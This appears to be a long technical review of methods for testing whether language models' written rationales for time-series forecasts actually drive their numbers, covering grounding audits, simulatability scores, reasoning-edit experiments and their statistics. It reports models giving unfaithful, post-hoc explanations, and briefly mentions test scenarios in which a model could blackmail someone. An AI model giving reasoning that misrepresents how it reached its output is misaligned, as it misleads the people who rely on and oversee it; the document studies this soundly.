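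The judge also graded each rationale as a whole on three criteria. Factual grounding strictly tests whether the data support the rationale's premises. Inference validity requires each key step to follow from the stated premises, even if those premises are false. Conclusion consistency requires the rationale's conclusion to match the system's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Share of rationales that passed | TimeOmni-1 | TimeOmni-VL |
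|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Inference validity | 27.3% | 34.3% |
| Conclusion consistency | 64.0% | 92.2% |

A grounding rate of 2.1% is compatible with about half the claims being true if a rationale passes only when all its claims are true. If each claim independently has a 49.4% chance of being true, a rationale with five claims would pass 2.9% of the time.

This judge is better validated than TFRBench's. A human annotator who couldn't see its labels checked 240 claims and 100 rationales, and agreed with it on 95.8% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92 for the claims and between 0.84 and 0.97 for the three grades. The rates may not apply to the best current models, because both audited systems build on models with about 7 billion parameters. The rates also cover all six kinds of question, most of which have short answers that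 are easier to match to a conclusion than 96 forecast values.

If the two rates in TimeOmni-VL cover the same rationales, at least 81% of the rationales (the 92.2% that matched minus the 11.2% that passed) reached a conclusion that matched the answer but failed the grounding test. A forecaster would make the same kind of error if it wrote "demand has risen 5% a week, so next week will be 5% higher" and raised every value by 5% when demand had been falling. A judge that only compares the text with the forecast would pass this explanation.

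Checking both the premises and whether the answer matches the conclusion can still miss an error. TimeOmni-1 was asked which of two series had the higher amplitude, defined as the maximum minus the minimum. It correctly calculated 14 for series A and 7.29 for series B, but then concluded that series B had the higher amplitude and answered accordingly. This explanation would pass both checks because the error is in the step from the amplitudes to the conclusion.

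## Can the forecast be rebuilt from the explanation alone?

Suppose a colleague at the utility gets the past two weeks of demand and the model's rationale, but not its forecast, and tries to guess the 24 values the model gave. If her guesses are closer than they would have been with the history alone, the rationale contains information about the forecast. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's output.

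An explanation can be well written without containing enough information to rebuild the forecast. *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series* (Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt, 2026) grades explanations of forecasts for the NASDAQ-100 share index on readability, contradictions and persuasiveness. An explanation vague enough to suit almost any forecast could do well on all three.

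### Scoring the rebuild

A simple score compares the reader's average error with and without the rationale:

score = 1 − (error with history and rationale) / (error with history alone)

If the colleague misses the model's values by 10 megawatts on average with the history alone, and by 4 when she also has the rationale, the score is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. A score of 1 means she rebuilt the forecast perfectly, 0 means the rationale didn't help, and a negative score means it made her estimates worse. The errors are measured from the model's forecast, not from actual demand, so a rationale can score 1 even if the forecast is very inaccurate.

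Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a score of the same form for yes-or-no answers. If a reader predicts the model's answers with accuracy a without the explanation and b with it, their score is

(b − a) / (1 − a) = 1 − (1 − b) / (1 − a)

where 1 − a and 1 − b are the reader's error rates. They note that the score is less stable when the reader already does well unaided. For example, a reader whose error goes from 0.5 megawatts to 1 gets a score of −1, although both rebuilds are almost perfect. Averaging the errors over many forecasts before dividing reduces this problem.

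### XForecast's two tests

*XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied simulatability to time series. Five models, from classical statistical methods to a time series foundation model, forecast yearly series from three public collections. None of them writes text, so a language model wrote the explanations afterwards from the history, the forecast and a statistical summary. GPT-4 served as the reader and received each explanation shortened to a tip of two or three sentences.

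In the direct test, GPT-4 gets the original history and the explanation, and predicts the forecast. In the synthetic test, GPT-4 first writes code that generates a new series to fit the explanation. The forecasting model forecasts this new series, and GPT-4 tries to predict that forecast from the original explanation. An explanation that only describes one forecast might pass the direct test but fail the synthetic one.

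This table gives the reader's error, averaged over the 15 combinations of forecasting model and collection, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 2.

| What the reader had besides the history | Direct error | Direct score | Synthetic error | Synthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.460 | – | 0.484 | – |
| Explanation of a random forecast | 0.303 | 0.34 | 0.406 | 0.16 |
| Explanation of the real forecast | 0.192 | 0.58 | 0.370 | 0.24 |

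(The headings in the paper's main table of results appear to be swapped. Its appendix and its comparison of explainers put the lower errors under the direct test, as above.)

The right explanation helped most, but in the direct test, explanations of random forecasts still produced more than half of the gain. On one of the three collections, they led to a few wildly wrong predictions. On the other two, they scored 0.46, not far below the 0.58 for the real explanations. Aksu and colleagues suggest that their system's text helps with forecasting in general. A fairer baseline would therefore be the reader's error when given a rationale for a different forecast, as in the mismatched baseline for agreement.

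People benefited less than GPT-4 did. Participants drew forecasts for 20 series before and after reading an explanation. Explanations that scored as useful on both tests improved their accuracy by 5%, and those that scored as not useful on both reduced it by 11%. The study left out examples on which the two tests disagreed, so it probably overstates how well the tests predict what helps people.

### How the score can mislead

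A rationale that lists the forecast values scores 1, because the reader only has to copy them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2020 warning by Hase and colleagues that text explanations can leak the answer this way. Aksu and colleagues told their explaining model not to use specific numbers, which prevents copying but rules out useful claims such as "a peak of about 580 megawatts". One could instead allow numbers and score only the hours whose values the text doesn't give.

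The choice of reader can matter more than the explanation. For one forecasting model, explanations cut GPT-4's error from 0.467 to 0.137, a score of 0.71. Llama-3-70B had a much lower error unaided but had difficulty using the explanations, which cut its error only from 0.190 to 0.183, a score of 0.04. Aksu and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it consistently benefited from good explanations. That makes the test more sensitive, but the high scores partly reflect GPT-4's large unaided error. The unaided error should therefore appear beside the score, preferably for several readers.

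Vague text also limits the score. If the usual peak is 560 megawatts, "the evening peak will be higher than usual" fits both a forecast peak of 565 and one of 620. A reader who guesses 580 misses the first by 15 and the second by 40. A low score here means the text is uninformative, but the text may still be faithful, since the model may have raised its forecast for the reason it gave.

### Explanations from another week or another model

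Later studies have compared explanations with stronger substitutes. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used the same French household as the group's earlier study, in which judges had given high grades to explanations of its electricity forecasts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were asked whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to the forecasting model's three most influential inputs, such as a 25% increase in a past week's use. They were right 53.3% of the time without the explanation and 57.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

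In another task, the readers estimated how large the forecast's error was. They were right 47.9% of the time with the correct explanation, 45.8% with one written for a different week, and 45.0% with none. Even without an explanation, the readers had the attributions it would have described, so the study measures only what the prose adds to them. It also covers just 60 weeks, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

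Mayne and colleagues got more encouraging results from 18 models on questions such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. The reader sees the model's answer for one patient and predicts its answer for another who differs in one or two features. An explanation that only repeats the first answer doesn't help, because the reader already knows it. The models' own explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

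Explanations by other models that had given the same answer were nearly as predictive as the model's own. GPT-5 had the largest gap among five model families, with its own explanations scoring 0.36 and those from other families 0.32. Mayne and colleagues take the consistent gap as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. Karvonen and colleagues did not find such an advantage in their experiments. Either way, most of the predictive value came from having a plausible explanation of the answer, whichever model wrote it.

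Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the genders.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits how high any explanation can score. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 0.78, because the model doesn't always give that answer. The model's explanations scored 0.36. Sampled forecasts vary too, so a rationale that correctly describes how a model usually forecasts may still score well below 1.

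### Stating the rule as code

If a model states its rule precisely enough to run as code, a computer can apply the rule, and the test doesn't need a human reader. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of 160 labelled points on a plane and asked it to label 40 more. They used 20 datasets with different patterns, such as spirals, stripes and checkerboards. In the same reply, the model had to explain its rule in words and write it as a short line of code. They ran the code to draw the boundaries it implied, then plotted these and the model's predictions over the true pattern.

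| Predictions | Stated rule | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Match the true pattern | Matches the true pattern | 6 |
| Match the true pattern | Does not match | 4 |
| Do not match | Does not match | 10 |

These categories show whether the predictions and the rule each match the true pattern, not whether they match each other. In the group of four, the predictions were largely right and the rule was wrong, so the model probably didn't get its predictions by applying the rule. In the group of ten, the model may have applied a bad rule, or stated a bad rule and made its predictions some other way. Even the six successes are weak evidence that the predictions followed from the rule, because two correct answers to the same problem will agree even if the model reached them separately.

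Another experiment in the study suggests that the model may instead have labelled each point according to the labelled points near it. On the same 20 patterns, its predictions closely resembled those of methods that work this way, and the closest method agreed with it on 91.6% of the plane. Garnelo and Czarnecki don't claim to know how the model works internally, but if it does compare nearby points, it isn't using a simple formula, and any formula it gives when asked is made up.

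A forecaster could do something similar by copying the shape of a few past days and then explaining the forecast as a trend plus a daily cycle. A tester could ask for the formula, run it for the 24 hours and compare the results with the forecast. This comparison is informative only if the model wrote the forecast values itself, because a forecast computed from the formula will always match it.

### Reading the reasoning and learning from it

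Reasoning can also contain information that ordinary readers miss. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) tried to predict two properties of a reasoning model from a single response. Rerun consistency is the chance that the model would give the same answer again. Counterfactual sensitivity is how much that chance falls when one part of the prompt, such as a piece of evidence, is removed. The researchers estimated the true values by running the model ten times on each version of the prompt.

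GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the question, reasoning and answer as plain text and estimated both properties. A trained predictor began as a copy of the model under study and learned from thousands of examples with known values. The table gives the rank correlation between estimates and true values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| | Rerun consistency, Qwen3.5-2B | Rerun consistency, OLMo-3-7B | Sensitivity, Qwen3.5-2B | Sensitivity, OLMo-3-7B |
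|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | 0.740 | 0.571 | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.308 | 0.522 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.305 | 0.417 | 0.672 |

The plain readers did poorly on rerun consistency, but on OLMo's sensitivity they came close to the trained predictor. Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information beyond its plain meaning, and their evidence for this is good on rerun consistency. For OLMo, a predictor trained with the reasoning reached 0.568 and one trained without it only 0.316, so the reasoning clearly contained something that GPT-5.4 and Claude missed. For sensitivity, leaving out the reasoning lowered the correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the prompt and answer already contained nearly everything the predictor used.

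For a forecast, rerun consistency would be the chance that the model puts the peak at 19:00 again when rerun. A planner would like to know this, and a trained predictor might be able to estimate it from the rationale. But the planner reads the rationale as plain text, without that training, so the predictor's rebuild score would overstate what she can learn from it.

### When models report their own weights

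Models can sometimes describe how they decide, even in numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. One character chose between condos, for example, and another between refrigerators. Each had five random weights between −100 and 100, and chose the option with the larger total

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

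where the x values are the option's attributes, such as ceiling height, on a common scale. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights.

The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was at most 0.10 for the models without the fine-tuning, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters left out of that training. For preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, it raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71.

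These reports are informative but far from exact. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones (0.54² = 0.29). Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that doubled every weight in its report could still get a perfect 1. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were examining their own workings. The models may have learned to describe their preferences as a side effect of learning the preferences.

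A forecasting model could similarly report that it gives last week's value a weight of 0.7 and yesterday's a weight of 0.3. If those values were 560 and 540 megawatts, a reader would expect the model to forecast 0.7 × 560 + 0.3 × 540 = 554 megawatts. Fitting the same formula to many of the model's forecasts would show whether it uses those weights. But the model may not use fixed weights, and a choice between two condos is a much simpler output than 24 hourly values.

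### Why a successful rebuild doesn't prove dependence

An explanation can help a reader predict an output simply because its writer knew the output or what produced it. In XForecast, a language model wrote every explanation after the forecast was complete, so the forecasts could not have depended on the explanations. The explanations still removed 58% of the reader's error in the direct test. Plunkett's models likewise made their choices in conversations that contained no stated weights, so their later reports can't have influenced those choices.

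Even when the model writes its rationale first, a reader may be able to rebuild the forecast from a rationale that didn't produce it. If the model copies its 19:00 peak from a grid operator's note, a reader with only the history and the rationale "demand will peak in the evening" can still rebuild the peak, which makes the peak appear to follow from the rationale. Giving the reader the whole prompt both with and without the rationale avoids this problem. But the model may also have chosen the forecast in hidden thinking, then written both the rationale and the numbers to match.

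A forecast can also depend on the stated reasoning even if a reader fails to rebuild it. For example, a model might write that the peak comes at 19:00 but put it in row 19 of a list that starts at 06:00. A reader would rebuild the forecast with the peak at 19:00 and get a mismatch, even though the model took the row number from its own text.

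## If the stated reasoning is edited, do the numbers change with it?

Even if a forecast agrees with its rationale and a reader can rebuild it from the rationale, the model might have given the same numbers after writing something else. To find out whether the numbers depend on the rationale, a tester has to edit the rationale, keep the history the same and ask for the numbers again. Comparing several samples from one prompt is a similar test, but it works only if the samples happen to differ on the feature of interest, and it can't show which words mattered.

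Agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its answer can be very misleading. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) found this with 12 language models in *Breaking the Chain*. Each model wrote an intermediate result, then a final answer that should follow from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the model traced a short computer program by listing the values of its variables step by step, then gave the program's output. The output of the largest model, Qwen3-235B with its thinking mode off, matched its own trace 74% of the time. When the researchers corrected or introduced a mistake in the trace and asked for the output again, it matched the edited trace only 17% of the time.

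The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output without the trace. In a chemistry grading task, the same model marked six to eight items as true or false and added up their weights. Its score matched its own marks 83% of the time and the edited marks just as often. Forecasting is more like the program task than the grading task, because the model can continue the history without using its rationale.

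### Four edits from 2023

Many later experiments build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which applied four edits to the reasoning a 175-billion-parameter model gave for questions from eight multiple-choice collections.

| Edit | What the researchers did | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Deleted everything after a given sentence and asked for the answer | Had the model already settled on an answer? |
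| Inserting a mistake | Had another model put an error in one sentence, then let the original model continue | Does the model ignore what the text says? |
| Paraphrasing | Had a model that couldn't see the question reword the reasoning | Does the exact wording carry hidden information? |
| Filler | Replaced the reasoning with rows of dots | Does extra computation help by itself? |

The effects of the first two edits varied widely between types of question. Removing all the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions. The collections ranked in almost the same order by how often inserted mistakes changed the answer. Filler didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing barely changed it, so neither extra computation nor hidden information in the wording seems to explain why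 reasoning helped.

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the edited sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which is 20% of 30%.

Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, but cutting it short changed more answers than on any other set except the algebra problems. A tester who only checked whether forecasts became less accurate without the rationale could therefore miss its influence.

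On seven of the eight collections, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Models also relied more on their reasoning for hard sums than for easy ones. Both results suggest that a model uses its written reasoning mainly when it can't get the answer without it.

### Harder questions, more dependence

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this idea on three small models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they counted the error as having carried through.

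| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy before the edits was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% on the three sets, so errors carried through more often where the questions were harder for it. The researchers had changed numbers in the school mathematics set but inserted false statements in the other two, so they also tried both kinds of edit on easy and hard questions. In a statistical model of all Gemma's results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%.

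On some tasks, the kind of edit mattered more than this suggests. In multi-step arithmetic, a changed number carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time, while a false statement did so only 18.6% of the time. In object counting, where the changed number was often irrelevant, it carried through 16.2% of the time, so an edit needs to alter something the model is using.

The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors carried through 24% of the time, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the three sets stay in the same order. The edits affected DeepSeek, which was trained to reason at length, much less, and the effect didn't show the same steady rise with difficulty.

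If forecasting follows the pattern seen in Gemma and Llama, editing the stated reasoning should barely change the forecast for a series with a regular weekly cycle. Edits should change the forecast more when the model can't read the answer directly from the history.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted whole arguments instead of changing single steps. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 questions. The researchers placed each argument at the start of another model's reasoning and let that model continue. They counted the result as faithful if the argument changed the model's reasoning or answer, and the model explained every change of position both with and without the insertion.

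Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the results failed. The pass rate was 24% on programming questions, 28% on mathematics and 70% on legal questions. Most failures were unexplained switches rather than cases where the argument had no effect.

Some models, such as gpt-oss, often dropped the flawed argument as soon as they took over, and their answers may well have followed from the new reasoning. The 49.7% is therefore not the share of answers that were independent of the reasoning. Qwen and DeepSeek models more often switched late, between the new reasoning and the explanation or answer that followed. Late switches are the worrying kind for a forecast, because the model would, for example, argue for a peak at 20:00 and then write numbers that peak at 16:00.

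### The response ratio

These studies count changed answers, but a forecast can change by any amount. When the edited feature is a time or a quantity, one can compare the size of the change in the forecast with the size of the change in the text:

response ratio = (measured value after the edit − measured value before) / (stated value after the edit − stated value before)

Suppose a rationale puts the peak at 16:00, and the forecast peaks then too. A tester changes the stated time to 20:00 and has the model write the numbers again. The new forecast peaks at 17:00. The stated peak moved 4 hours and the forecast's peak moved 1 hour, so the ratio of forecast shift to stated shift is 0.25.

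The procedure is:

1. Have the model write a rationale and a forecast.
2. Change one stated feature everywhere it appears in the rationale.
3. Keep the history, the rest of the rationale and the model's settings the same.
4. Delete the original numbers and have the model write new ones.
5. Measure the feature in both forecasts, using the same method each time, and calculate the ratio.

A ratio of 1 means that the forecast moved as far as the text did, 0 means that it didn't move, and a negative ratio means that it moved the other way. The ratio measures whether the forecast depends on the text, not whether the two agree. The model that put its 19:00 peak in row 19 of a list starting at 06:00 would score 1, because its peak moves as far as the stated time does, even though the forecast contradicts the text before and after the edit.

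A higher ratio isn't always better. If every past day peaked at 16:00, a sensible forecaster might give little weight to a stated peak of 20:00.

An average ratio of 0.25 can result from very different behaviour. In 20 repeated forecasts, every peak might move from 16:00 to 17:00, or five might move to 20:00 while the other 15 stay at 16:00. The average peak is 17:00 in both cases, but in the second, each forecast either moves fully with the edited text or doesn't move at all. The individual results should therefore appear beside the average.

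The edit may also change features of the forecast that it wasn't meant to change. Suppose the model in effect averages two daily waves of equal size. The wave from the history peaks at 16:00 and has a weight of 73%, and the wave from the text peaks at 20:00 and has a weight of 27%. The combined wave peaks at 17:00, but its amplitude is about 10% lower than that of either wave. A tester who measures only the peak time would miss the lower amplitude.

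*LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of an edit by how much less likely the original answer becomes:

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

where a is the original answer, q the question, r the original reasoning and r′ the edited reasoning. If the probability that the model writes 580 for 16:00 falls from 30% to 10%, the result is log 3, or about 1.1. This can detect an effect too small to show up in a few sampled forecasts. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the forecast moved in the direction of the edit.

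### Telling an effect from noise

A model that samples its output can move the peak by an hour with no edit at all. The tester therefore needs many forecasts from the original text and many from the edited text. Suppose the peak time has a standard deviation of 1.5 hours between samples. With 20 forecasts from each version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.47 hours

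Dividing by the 4-hour edit gives a standard error of 0.12 for the ratio. A measured ratio of 0.25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.48, so the text probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. With only five forecasts from each version, the interval would include zero.

A bigger edit makes the ratio less noisy, because the same random variation is divided by a larger number. It may also make the text less believable. Trying several sizes in both directions, such as 14:00, 18:00 and 20:00, would show whether the forecast follows small edits but not large ones. In Jia and Mu's experiments, the size of a numerical error hardly mattered. The rates for adding 1 to a number and for doubling it were within 4 percentage points of each other.

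Always choosing the most probable next token removes most of the random variation, but the test still needs a control. With this setting, Ahamed and colleagues got very different forecasts from five nearly identical plans for Apple's share price. A good control is a paraphrase of the reasoning that leaves the peak at 16:00. If rewording alone moves the forecast peak by an hour, a one-hour move after the real edit is little evidence that the forecast follows the stated reasoning.

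Results also vary between series. Suppose a tester makes 20 pairs of forecasts for each of 50 series. The 1,000 pairs are not independent, because a series with a very strong daily cycle may resist the edit in all 20. To allow for this, one can resample by series:

1. Draw 50 series at random from the original 50, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all 20 pairs for each series drawn, and calculate the average ratio.
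3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages as the confidence interval.

If several series come from the same town, it is safer to draw whole towns.

### Contradictions and unnatural text

If a tester changes the stated peak time from "16:00" to "20:00" but the next sentence still mentions "this late-afternoon high" or explains that offices are busiest then, the rationale contradicts itself. A forecast that still peaks at 16:00 might be following the unedited sentences. Rewriting those sentences too removes the contradiction but also changes the stated cause. Running both versions shows how much the surrounding text affects the forecast.

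The history may contradict the edit too. The tester can't fix that without changing the input, which is a different experiment.

A more basic objection is that the model would never have written the edited text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that, for example, expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they had the model write the next sentence many times from the same point and kept versions with the desired meaning.

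The sentences from elsewhere had small, unstable effects on the decision. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated the blackmail or the whistleblowing. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect on the reasoning that followed, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. The model often ignored a sentence that didn't fit or quickly overrode it.

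A similar test for a forecast would keep the rationale up to the sentence about the peak, sample that sentence from the model 200 times, and select the versions that put the peak at 20:00. These may differ from the 16:00 versions in other ways, such as mentioning a late sunset, so the test measures the effect of the whole sentence, not just the time. If none of the 200 versions gives 20:00, the tester has to use a time the model sometimes writes or insert 20:00 by hand.

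Macar and colleagues also found that a model may repeat an idea after someone removes it. If a tester deletes the sentence about a 16:00 peak and lets the reasoning continue, "16:00" may reappear two sentences later. They resampled the reasoning until the idea no longer came back, and only then measured the effect of removing it.

Their results concern decisions, not numerical forecasts. If they also hold for forecasts, a low response ratio after a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on the stated reasoning, since the edit may have had little effect only because the sentence was odd. A high ratio is stronger evidence that the forecast does depend on the stated reasoning, provided that the edit is made where the model normally writes its reasoning.

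Inserting edited text into a model's reasoning can be hard. Han and colleagues note that closed commercial models often check whether their reasoning has been altered. When the researchers put the reasoning in an ordinary message instead, models frequently treated it as something the user had written. If a forecaster then moved its peak to 20:00, it might just be obeying the user. Hidden thinking causes a related problem, because a model that still has its original thinking can take the 16:00 peak from there even after the visible rationale has been edited.

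### Edits to a model that writes its forecast as text

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing experiment on forecasting in *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*. They trained Time-R1, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to reason about a series and then write the forecast as text. They gave it the original history with either the reasoning for another series or its own reasoning with the main conclusions reversed, so that a rising trend became a falling one. They also trained a version to forecast without reasoning. The table gives the mean squared error with the original reasoning and the increase under each change.

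| Dataset | Original error | No reasoning | Another series' reasoning | Reversed conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly (ETTh1) | 5.88 | +3.2% | +10.9% | +14.1% |
| Electricity, every 15 minutes (ETTm2) | 5.67 | +4.3% | +11.5% | +15.1% |
| Wind | 1,354 | +6.9% | +17.5% | +22.3% |

The history stayed the same, so the wrong reasoning presumably caused the larger errors. This is good evidence that Time-R1's numbers depend on its stated reasoning to some extent. Wrong reasoning also led to larger errors than no reasoning, although that comparison involves a separately trained model.

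The experiment doesn't show how far the forecasts moved, or whether they moved in the direction of the edit. On ETTh1, reversing the conclusions raised the mean squared error by 0.83. If the changes in the forecast were unrelated to its original errors, their typical size was √0.83, or about 0.9, compared with √5.88, or about 2.4, for the original errors. If they were related, the changes could have been larger or smaller. Comparing the forecasts from before and after the edit would answer both questions. The reversal also altered the trend, seasonality and volatility together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

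Time-R1's training may have taught it to use its reasoning when it forecasts. Its first training examples gave reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written to lead up to the true future values, and then the values themselves. A general-purpose model has not been trained to forecast this way.

*STRIDE* (2026) trains a forecaster that receives a language model's reasoning as input. Shuffling the reasoning between series during training made the forecasts less accurate, which shows that the system learns something from correctly paired reasoning. It does not show that editing a particular rationale would change the forecast.

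There appears to be no published experiment that edits the stated reasoning of a language model with no special training in forecasting and then measures how its numbers change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) edits the evidence in the prompt, rather than the reasoning, and measures how the forecasts change.

### TimeOmni-o1

The most direct test of an edited forecast instruction comes from a system in which the language model doesn't write the numbers. In TimeOmni-o1, Zhang and colleagues use the language model Qwen3.5-9B to steer the time series foundation model Chronos-2. A forecast takes five steps:

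1. Chronos-2 encodes the history.
2. A small network compresses the encoding into vectors, which the language model reads along with background information and a description of an event, such as a holiday.
3. The language model writes its reasoning, which ends with an instruction about the event's effect, including its relative size.
4. A second network compresses the language model's hidden states (its internal activations), which also cover the history and the event description, into 16 vectors.
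5. The 16 vectors adjust Chronos-2's processing of the history, and Chronos-2 produces a quantile forecast.

The adjustment in each block of Chronos-2 is

h ← h + tanh(g) × CrossAttn(h, Z)

where h is Chronos-2's representation of the series, Z is the set of 16 vectors and g is a number learned in training. CrossAttn is a calculation that lets each part of the series draw on the vectors. If g were 0, the language model would have no effect on that block. Even when the effect is large, it is an addition to what Chronos-2 already has from the history.

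Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-5.4 judge how well each forecast fitted the text the system wrote for it. The judge saw the text, a plot of the forecast and its median values, but not the actual outcome. The average score was 3.26 out of 5, compared with 2.53 when the judge saw a forecast with the text for a different, randomly chosen sample.

The text is therefore somewhat specific to its forecast, but the fit is mediocre. In the rubric, a 3 means the broad direction is right but a detail is clearly wrong. The random partners could also come from a different field, which probably widened the gap.

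The researchers then tested whether the forecast depended on the instruction. They replaced the instruction's sentence about relative size with each of five statements in turn, which put the peak at a small fraction of the series' typical highs, well below them, moderately below them, close to them, or well above them. They left the rest of the text and the history unchanged. For each version, they measured the highest value of the median forecast in the period the instruction covered.

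In 97.0% of samples, the peak was higher with the highest statement than with the lowest, where chance would give 50%. The average rank correlation between the five statements and the five peaks was 0.74. With five items, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

so a perfect match gives 1, and swapping two neighbours gives 0.9.

A correlation of 0.74 doesn't establish that the system distinguishes "well below" from "moderately below". A forecaster that always gave the lowest peak for the lowest statement and the highest peak for the highest one, but ordered the middle three at random, would score higher. Its squared rank differences would add up to 4 on average, for a correlation of 0.80. The actual result may still be a mixture of perfectly ordered samples and badly ordered ones.

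Neither figure measures the size of the response. Peaks of 500, 501, 502, 503 and 504 megawatts would score 1 for correlation and 100% for direction, even though the differences are too small to matter for planning. To calculate a response ratio, one would first have to turn the statements into numbers, for instance by asking people what percentage of a typical high they take "well below" to mean.

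The edits left contradictions in the text. One sample forecasts solar power in Melbourne on a day of drizzle, and its reasoning describes low, erratic output. The edit changed only the statement about size, to "well above" typical highs, and left that description in place. Contradictions like this would probably weaken the forecast's response to the edit, which makes the 97.0% more convincing.

The main limitation is that the researchers edited annotations, not text that TimeOmni-o1 had written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the annotations after seeing the future values, though it was instructed not to cite them. TimeOmni-o1 trained on annotations of this kind, which would encourage it to treat the size statement as reliable. It also trained partly on its own text and may respond to that text in the same way, but the researchers didn't test this in the edit experiment.

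The result also covers only one sentence. That sentence must have moved the peak, since nothing else changed, but the rest of the forecast could come from the history, or from information about the event that is in the hidden states but missing from the stated reasoning. A version of the system trained without reasoning suggests that this can happen. In one solar example, the previous three days peaked at about 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts, and the weather report mentioned clouds and showers. The version without reasoning lowered the peak to 820 megawatts when given the report. The full system forecast 1,144, and the actual peak was 1,090.

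None of this transfers to an ordinary language model that writes its numbers as text, because such a model lacks the dedicated route that TimeOmni-o1 has from its language model to its forecaster. Training adjusted that route to reduce TimeOmni-o1's forecast errors.

### Does weak support for wrong answers rule out rationalization?

TimeOmni-o1 also answers questions about time series, but Zhang and colleagues did not edit the reasoning behind these answers. Instead, they had GPT-5.4 score how well the reasoning supported each answer. The average was 4.90 for correct answers and 4.43 for wrong ones, and wrong answers scored lower in all 12 fields. The researchers argue that post-hoc rationalizations would support wrong answers as strongly as correct ones, so the gap suggests that the answers depend on the reasoning.

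A system that picks its answer first and then justifies it could also explain correct answers better than wrong ones, so this gap doesn't show that the answers follow from the reasoning. Suppose a system has to count the sharp drops in a series that has three. If it settled on 2 first, it would have to justify that number despite the third drop, and its explanation might well be weaker than one for the correct answer.

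A system whose answers depended on its reasoning might show no gap in support between right and wrong answers. If it overlooked one of three drops, listed the other two and answered 2, its reasoning would fully support the wrong answer. Low support for wrong answers could instead mean that the system sometimes gives answers that don't match its reasoning, which is evidence against dependence. Difficult questions could also cause both confused reasoning and wrong answers, regardless of which came first.

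The judging may also have created part of the gap. GPT-5.4 had instructions to ignore whether the answer was correct, but its prompt also contained the annotated reasoning, which leads to the correct answer. With a good argument for 3 in its prompt, a judge may be less likely to rate an argument for 2 as convincing.

Editing the reasoning would be a better test here too. If the system lists three drops and answers 3, the tester could delete one from the list, update any total in the text to match, and ask for the answer again. A system that counts from its list should now answer 2.

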